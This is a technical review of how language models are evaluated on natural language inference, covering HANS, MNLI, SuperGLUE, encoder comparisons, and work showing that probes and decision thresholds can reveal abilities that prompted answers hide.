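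The size of the training set matters too. If counterexamples make up 0.5% of the data, 2,000 sentences contain 10 of them and 20,000 contain 100. Under the same assumptions, BERT would follow the opening word when trained on the smaller set and agreement when trained on the larger one. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) extends the idea of description length to a general theory in which a model's preferred feature changes with the amount of training data, and reports that the theory accurately predicted how models behaved on unfamiliar data. The theory would help to explain why 405 swapped sentences, about 0.1% of MNLI, changed BERT's accuracy on HANS so much.

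### Rare counterexamples in MNLI

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) tested how encoder and data interact on NLI. They fine-tuned several encoders on MNLI for 20 epochs, with five random seeds each.

| Encoder | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's architecture, random weights | None | 67.9 | 49.9 |
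| BERT | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 |
| RoBERTa | About 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | About 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 |

Replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised scores by 11.6 points on HANS but only 2.9 points on MNLI. The two models have the same architecture, so the HANS gain is among the cleaner results of swapping encoders.

Tu and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain in the training data. They found 727 MNLI pairs that contradict the shortcut because every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment. (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen had counted 261 exceptions to the overlap rule, presumably because they matched words differently.) They sorted the non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed them, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily, and once they had removed 6.4% of the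 training data, most of the pretrained models performed close to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower accuracy.

Neither RoBERTa's better features nor the counterexamples can explain this alone. RoBERTa still needs the counterexamples, and the model with random weights stayed at 50% even when it was trained on them. Removing the counterexamples does exaggerate the effect somewhat, because taking out about 25,000 pairs (6.4% of MNLI) also makes overlap a better guide to the label.

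RoBERTa's accuracy gain over BERT was also similar on all three parts of HANS, at 12.7 points on lexical overlap, 11.2 on subsequences and 10.9 on constituents. Tu and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved most on lexical overlap because about 85% of the 727 pairs contradict only the general lexical overlap rule, but the gains were more evenly spread than those pairs.

Extra data had a narrower effect. Training BERT on MNLI together with SNLI and two paraphrase corpora raised its scores by 13.7 points on lexical overlap, 2.8 on constituents and 0.4 on subsequences. RoBERTa gained nothing overall from the same extra data. RoBERTa, the better encoder, seems to have generalized from a few counterexamples to types that MNLI hardly covers, while the added data mostly helped BERT with the type that MNLI already covered.

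How much a better encoder helps depends on how hard the feature is to learn. Tu and colleagues repeated the comparison on paraphrase, training on QQP and testing on PAWS, the set with scrambled words. RoBERTa scored 42.6% and BERT 36.1%, both worse than guessing. QQP has 247 counterexamples of this kind, but PAWS sentences are longer than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2, and have more complicated grammar. When the researchers trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. In terms of description length, word order takes more bits to learn from long, varied sentences than from templates.

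Training time also affects accuracy on HANS. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth, because the model fits rare examples last. The same BERT scored 62.5% on HANS here, but 53.8% in an earlier, shorter run. Two encoders can therefore score differently on HANS just because one trained longer.

### Scores of encoders after BERT

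The GLUE diagnostic set has a longer record of results than HANS, but the comparisons are less controlled. In May 2019, UniLM, a Microsoft encoder, scored 38.4 on it, according to Wizwand's *Natural Language Understanding on GLUE (test) (Including WNLI and AX)*. That table labels the scores as accuracy, but 38.4 must be R3 multiplied by 100, since a model that always answered entailment would get 42% right. UniLM scored 87% on ordinary MNLI pairs, slightly better than BERT-large. Its 38.4 corresponds to roughly 60% accuracy on the diagnostic pairs, against about 87% for people. The 38.4 was 10 points above the best ELMo baseline that Wang and colleagues had reported a year earlier, but less than half the human score of 80.

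Since then, the best-known results have come from SuperGLUE, whose headline score is an average over eight tasks. When SuperGLUE appeared in 2019, the best model trailed people by nearly 20 points, as VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* recounts. The human average is 89.8. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists these later scores:

| Model | Year | SuperGLUE average |
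|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 84.6 |
| T5, with 11 billion weights | 2019 | 89.3 |
| DeBERTa, several models combined | 2021 | 90.3 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 2021 | 90.6 |
| ST-MoE-32B | 2022 | 91.2 |
| Vega v2 | 2022 | 91.3 |

A single DeBERTa model, without the others, scored 89.9, as Microsoft (2021) announced, one tenth of a point above people.

These averages exclude SuperGLUE's broad-coverage diagnostic set, so a model can pass the human average and still fall short of humans on the expert-written pairs. The models also differ in size, architecture, pretraining text and training recipe, so the rise from RoBERTa to T5 could come from new features, features that are easier to extract, or better fine-tuning.

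Active competition on SuperGLUE ended in 2022, so its leaderboard doesn't show how encoders released in 2025 and 2026 perform. Testing them on this question would require the design Tu and colleagues used, in which each encoder is trained with the same classifier and several seeds on the same MNLI data, with and without the rare counterexamples.

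## Asking the same question of generative language models

Researchers now seldom train a separate classifier for NLI. Generative models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 continue a text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. To test one on NLI, a researcher writes a prompt containing the premise, the hypothesis and a question about them, and takes the continuation as the answer. A wrong answer is as ambiguous as it was with BERT, because the model's internal vectors may lack the information the inference needs, or they may contain it but the step that turns them into a word fails to use it.

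### The output layer as a classifier

When a generative model has processed a prompt, it has a vector h for the last position. Its output layer has one row of weights for every word piece in the vocabulary, and it multiplies each row by h to score each possible next word. If the question calls for "yes" or "no", only two rows matter:

margin = (w_yes − w_no) · h

The model answers "yes" when the margin is positive and "no" when it is negative. BERT's head is also a linear function of one vector, but its developer fits it to NLI labels. Pretraining instead fits the rows for "yes" and "no" to predict where those words occur in ordinary text, so the margins for valid and invalid conclusions won't necessarily fall on opposite sides of zero.

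The wording of the prompt matters in two ways. The phrasing of the question changes h, because the vector depends on everything before it. The choice of answer words determines which rows act as the classifier, so asking for "true" or "false" uses a different classifier from asking for the letter A or B. A model that writes freely may also produce none of the expected words.

Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, avoided that last problem by listing the labels as lettered options and taking the letter the model gave the highest probability. They tested six pretrained models with no further tuning, three from Llama 3.1 (with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights) and three from Mistral. With no worked examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on four of the five NLI sets. One example raised accuracy significantly, and the gains levelled off at around ten. Unlike the pairs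 that researchers added to MNLI, worked examples in a prompt do not change the model's weights, so the gain came from giving the same network a longer input. A single example can hardly teach inference, so it probably helps mainly by showing what kind of answer the prompt calls for.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

A model that answers immediately has to work out the inference in one pass through its layers. If it writes out its reasoning first, it makes another pass for every word, and each pass can use what it has already written. It might write that the doctor saw the lawyer, then that the hypothesis has the lawyer seeing the doctor, before giving its answer. A feature that was hard to read from the vectors after the first pass may be easy to read by the end. Whether a model "has" a feature therefore depends partly on how much it is allowed to write before answering.

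Reasoning helps most with complicated grammar. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, and reasoning greatly improved their answers at every level of nesting. Claude gained most on implausible sentences, where common sense does not suggest who did what. Its accuracy on easy questions about these sentences rose by 48.9 points at the sixth level of complexity. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on plausible sentences. Even with reasoning, the models correctly answered only about 60% of the hardest questions about deeply nested sentences.

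Reasoning can also change how a model interprets a sentence. In strict logic, "some of the guests left" is true even if all of them left, but most listeners would assume that some stayed. According to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), reasoning makes models take "some" and "or" literally. Turning it on lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B by 37 points on test items about "some" and 62 on those about "or". Whether the literal reading counts as an error depends on the labeling convention, and HANS merged the neutral and contradiction labels partly to avoid such disputes.

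### Where the scores stand

The gap between models and humans that started the debate has closed on some diagnostic sets but not on others, and nobody seems to have measured it recently on the set that first revealed it.

| Set | Latest score found for a large generative model | People |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 91% (GPT-4o, 2025 test) | 89% to 92% |
| HANS | 82% (GPT-4o, 2025 test) | 76% (crowdworkers), 97% (linguists) |
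| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | Below 70% (Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 test) | No comparable figure |
| GLUE diagnostic set | None | R3 of 80 |

Generative models have closed the gap with humans on MNLI. Min, Yang and Wein reported in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) that GPT-4o reached 91% without examples or any training for the task by the researchers. Many of the answers still marked wrong are debatable. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found that every one left some room for interpretation. On one of them, 31 of 100 people had chosen the model's answer.

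On HANS, GPT-4o does better than crowdworkers but worse than linguists. Its 82% is far above the 52% that Min, Yang and Wein got from BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, averaged over ten runs. But HANS scores can easily mislead. When Min, Yang and Wein added to the prompt a graph of each sentence's meaning, in a notation called Abstract Meaning Representation, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MNLI. They traced both changes to the graphs, which exaggerated small differences in wording and made GPT-4o answer "not entailed" more often. This helps on HANS, where half the pairs are non-entailments with nearly identical wording.

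Smaller generative models still show BERT's pattern. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that a prompted Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights got 98.9% of the entailed HANS pairs right but only 42.3% of the non-entailed pairs. With the best possible threshold, the model would get about 85% right overall instead of 70.6%, according to the same rough estimate that gave 78% for BERT. If the estimate holds, a badly placed threshold accounts for about half of the model's errors. There seem to be no HANS scores for the leading models of 2026.

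Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is harder by design. In each of three rounds, annotators wrote hypotheses meant to fool a strong model, and other annotators checked them. The model was then trained on the results before the next round. Madaan and colleagues found that the large models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT on ANLI, but did not compare them with people. The large models' scores, though below 70%, are still well above the published scores for RoBERTa-large, which are 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3.

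Much smaller generative models have also outscored RoBERTa-large on these rounds. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) put a classification head on a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights and trained two versions. One read the sentences, and the other read only lists of facts extracted from them, such as that a girl is playing. The version that read extracted facts matched RoBERTa-large on rounds 2 and 3, with 48.0% and 44.9%, and the version that read sentences scored 9 to 14 points higher. Another 600,000 training pairs added only 0.6 points to the version that read extracted facts. The researchers knew that its input had lost details such as dates and comparisons, and the missing-feature explanation predicts that more data will barely help in that case.

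The GLUE diagnostic set has dropped out of model comparisons. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) still lists it alongside similar Arabic and Chinese sets, but no score for a current generative model has turned up, so published results don't show whether the original gap, 28 for models against 80 for humans, has closed. Madaan and colleagues noted in 2024 that GPT-3's was the only major language model release to have reported any NLI score.

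The most recent comparison with people, *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026), uses different material. It gave 315 Hebrew NLI pairs to two human annotators and two small commercial models. The annotators matched the set's automatically assigned labels 82.9% and 89.1% of the time, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched them 79.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 73.7%. With 315 pairs, the sampling error is about 2 points, so Gemini's score is hardly distinguishable from the weaker annotator's. Contradictions caused most of the difficulty. The better annotator recognized 81% of them, and GPT-5.4 mini recognized 46%. Both models are the cheap versions in their families, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

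### A model that always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give the clearest case of a misplaced threshold in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They built 600 short logical arguments from 30 proof structures, each set in 20 topics. Every argument appeared twice, once with its valid conclusion and once with a conclusion made invalid by a single edit, usually adding or removing a negation. The prompt listed the premises and the candidate conclusion and asked for one word, YES or NO. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered YES all 1,200 times and so scored 50%.

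The model's answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones at all. Villuri and colleagues then measured how well its margins ranked the conclusions, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion has a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and the margins scored 0.887. But every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model gave the same answer every time.

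Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0% by changing only the decision threshold. They fitted a new threshold on 29 of the proof structures, tested it on the 30th, and repeated this for each structure. The threshold was about 2.93, which means accepting a conclusion only if the model rates YES about 19 times as likely as NO. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.887 allows about 80% accuracy at best, so a different threshold would add little.

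Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, the AUC barely changed (from 0.880 to 0.893), and accuracy reached 81.9%. Such a shift would also explain why one or two examples helped Madaan's models so much, although nobody measured those models' margins. Letting Qwen3-0.6B reason at length raised its accuracy to 90.2%, well above what any threshold could achieve on its immediate answers, so the reasoning must have added computation.

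| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, one fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of a linear probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model on free answers because 113 of its answers contained neither YES nor NO. This is another readout failure, unrelated to the threshold.

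The probe row shows how much information in the model's internal vectors did not reach the output. Villuri and colleagues trained each probe on these vectors and tested it on proof structures absent from its training data. The probe beat the margin by 0.076 at 0.6B and by only 0.008 at 8B, so most of the information it could read had reached the output.

They also tested five models from three families with three phrasings of the prompt, four pairs of answer words and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations where the answer words had a meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ranking changed far less. A model can therefore look competent or incompetent depending on the phrasing. In the other 30 combinations, the answers were arbitrary letters. With one order of the options, the 4B model's AUC was 0.03, which means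 its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because the model has matched the letters to the wrong meanings.

Some of the signal has little to do with logic. A probe given only the conclusion still reached an AUC of 0.817, against 0.962 with the premises, since a sentence with a stray negation often looks odd by itself. The exception was a small group of foils that swapped who did what to whom. On these, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so it must have been comparing the conclusion with the premises. HANS tests this kind of reasoning, but Villuri and colleagues give these figures for the probe, not for the margin.

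Finally, they found that neither a threshold nor a probe could recover much in a maze task, where the model had to judge whether an ant ended up at a given position after a series of moves. For paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. The model again answered YES every time, but here it did so because it had not computed the answer.

### A gap that no threshold can close

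Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found a larger gap, which they place at the output stage. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one leaving, a pattern linguists call object control. In "John promised Mary to leave", John is the one leaving, which is called subject control. A rule that picks the nearest noun gets the first right and the second wrong, much as the overlap rule does with the two halves of HANS.

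Their 48 sentences, in English, Chinese and German, are split evenly between the two types. For each sentence, they measured in three ways whether the correct person scored higher than the other. The first was the model's answer, taken as whichever of two continuations, one for each person, the model gave the higher probability. The second applied the model's output layer to its internal vectors at every layer and kept the best layer's score. The third was a linear probe, also at its best layer.

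On all 48 sentences, Qwen3-14B scored 0.792 by both its answers and the output-layer readout, and 1.000 by the probe. Nearly all the errors were in subject control. When choosing between paraphrases, the model scored 0.958 on object-control sentences and 0.583 on subject-control ones, while the probe scored 1.000 on both. The gap between answers and probe was widest for Qwen3-0.6B on subject-control questions, where the answers scored 0.250, the readout 0.667 and the probe 0.903.

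The two studies locate the failure differently largely because they tested different kinds of answer. Villuri and colleagues asked about one conclusion at a time, so each answer depended on whether the margin was above or below zero, and a general bias towards "yes" could ruin every answer. Lu and colleagues compared two candidates for the same sentence. That comparison has no threshold, so a bias towards "yes" cannot affect it, and a wrong choice means the model ranked the two people wrongly. In the logic task, the ranking was mostly sound.

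The probes also used vectors from different positions. Villuri and colleagues took vectors from the end of the prompt or from the answer, close to where the output layer reads. Lu and colleagues used the vectors of the two names and the verb. Those vectors may contain the information about who leaves without it ever reaching the last position, where the model predicts its next word, just as a feature in BERT's word vectors may never reach CLS. In that case the loss occurs before the output layer, when the model moves information between positions.

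With only 48 sentences, 24 of each type, the 0.583 corresponds to 14 right answers out of 24. The probe's score is the best over all layers and five combinations of vectors, which means 200 probes for a model with 40 layers. If they all guessed independently, the best would get about 70% of the 48 items right. Chance could therefore explain the 0.604 and 0.625 that Lu and colleagues report as the probe ceilings of Gemma-4 E4B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, though it can't explain a perfect score.

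They also tested the probe on main verbs held out of its training, one at a time. In the 14B model, it still identified the right person. In the six smaller models, its success on subject control depended largely on recognizing particular verbs. A probe that has learned that "promise" goes with the first noun hasn't found a representation of who leaves, so only the 14B result clearly supports the paper's title.

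### Whether the model could act on what a probe reads

Several researchers have concluded from results like these that language models encode knowledge that doesn't appear in their outputs. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, estimated in 2025 that models' internal states held 40% more factual knowledge than their outputs showed. Villuri and colleagues think that much of this literature has mistaken bad thresholds for hidden knowledge, and recommend comparing every probe with the model's own margin.

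They also found a more basic problem when models write out the conclusions themselves. They trained probes to predict which conclusions would be correct, but ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well, because these models' wrong answers were often fragments. Predicting correctness in that experiment therefore did not require access to the model's internal state.

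Even a probe that beats the margin has an advantage over the model, because it has trained on labelled examples. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested whether models register what a user's request requires, such as looking something up, calculating or changing something in the world. Linear probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights classified 92.5% to 94.8% of requests correctly into eight classes. The same models did substantially worse when asked to name the class. But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompts contained only four examples. The researchers had also invented the classes and the rules for borderline cases. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as only seeking information, even if the user means to book. A model shown four examples may not have learned those conventions.

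A more direct test is to push the internal vectors in the direction the probe reads and see whether the answer changes. When Lu and colleagues did this, the push had no effect. Copying in vectors from another run raised accuracy on subject-control questions by 0.37. In the instruction-tuned models, however, copying worked best about ten layers after the layer where the probe read the feature most easily, while in models without instruction tuning the two layers coincided. So a probe can read a feature from a layer where changing it doesn't affect the answer, as in the earlier experiments that erased features from BERT.

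*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) identified attention heads in Gemma 3 1B that link a word or phrase to a distant place in the sentence where it belongs, as "which book" belongs after "read" in "which book did she read". Multiplying the output of these heads by 1.5 raised the model's HANS accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, and multiplying it by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6%. The model seems to have some syntactic capacity that it underuses when answering, but amplifying it recovered very little. Overall accuracy could also have risen because the model answered "not entailed" more often, not because its judgement improved.

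### Do the models still rely on surface patterns?

Computational linguist Shalom Lappin thinks the remaining gap is real. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), he argues that language models handle inference mainly by sophisticated pattern recognition. He writes that they match people on data like their training data, but their performance drops quickly on other data. He does not go so far as to treat them as "stochastic parrots" that only reproduce their training text, and he accepts that they often outperform people on grammar.

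His evidence on NLI is old, though. Two of his three sources, from 2019 and 2021, found that BERT's accuracy dropped on unfamiliar NLI sets and that it scored suspiciously well after training on scrambled sentences. The third, a 2024 study by Sadat and Caragea, used sentence pairs from computer science papers. Experts scored an F1 of 89.3 and non-experts 79.8, while fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 77.2 and Llama 2, prompted with three examples, 51.8.

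These figures support a weaker conclusion than the one Lappin draws. RoBERTa was within 3 points of non-experts, and it lost only about 2 points when the test pairs came from a different branch of computer science. Llama 2's low score came from a prompt, and the logic experiments show that such scores can fall far below a model's ability. Llama 2 is also several generations old. GPT-4o's 91% on MNLI without examples looks more like general ability than memorized tests, because when Madaan and colleagues searched Llama's pretraining text for overlap with the NLI sets, they found no sign that it had raised the scores they studied.

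Lappin's section on grammar describes a similar reversal. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues reported that Transformer models fell below chance on verb agreement in long nested sentences, where people do better. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions. When he put two examples in the prompt, a model with 7 billion weights did at least as well as people. The earlier failure was therefore at least partly due to how the models were prompted.

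Supporters of the models also have direct evidence against the parrot view. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested whether models could follow the rules of invented languages. A search of several text collections found none of the distinctive prompts or answers, so the models can't have copied their correct answers word for word. But following a rule stated in the prompt is a different skill from judging what an ordinary sentence implies.

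The best current evidence for Lappin's view comes from outside NLI. *Caliper* (2026) replaced nouns in questions about causes and hypothetical events while keeping the causal structure the same. The accuracy of nine frontier models fell by an average of 29.6 points on the CRASS benchmark and 18.0 on e-CARE. Their accuracy on the original CRASS questions was 90% to 96%. The models were somewhat more likely to change their answers when more nouns were replaced.

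This shows that the models' answers depend heavily on particular words, but some of that dependence may be legitimate. A person can't say what would have happened if a man had not drunk the poison without knowing that it was poison. If the replacement removes that knowledge, people would lose accuracy too. Only testing people on the same altered questions could show how much of the 29.6-point drop reflects a weakness specific to the models.
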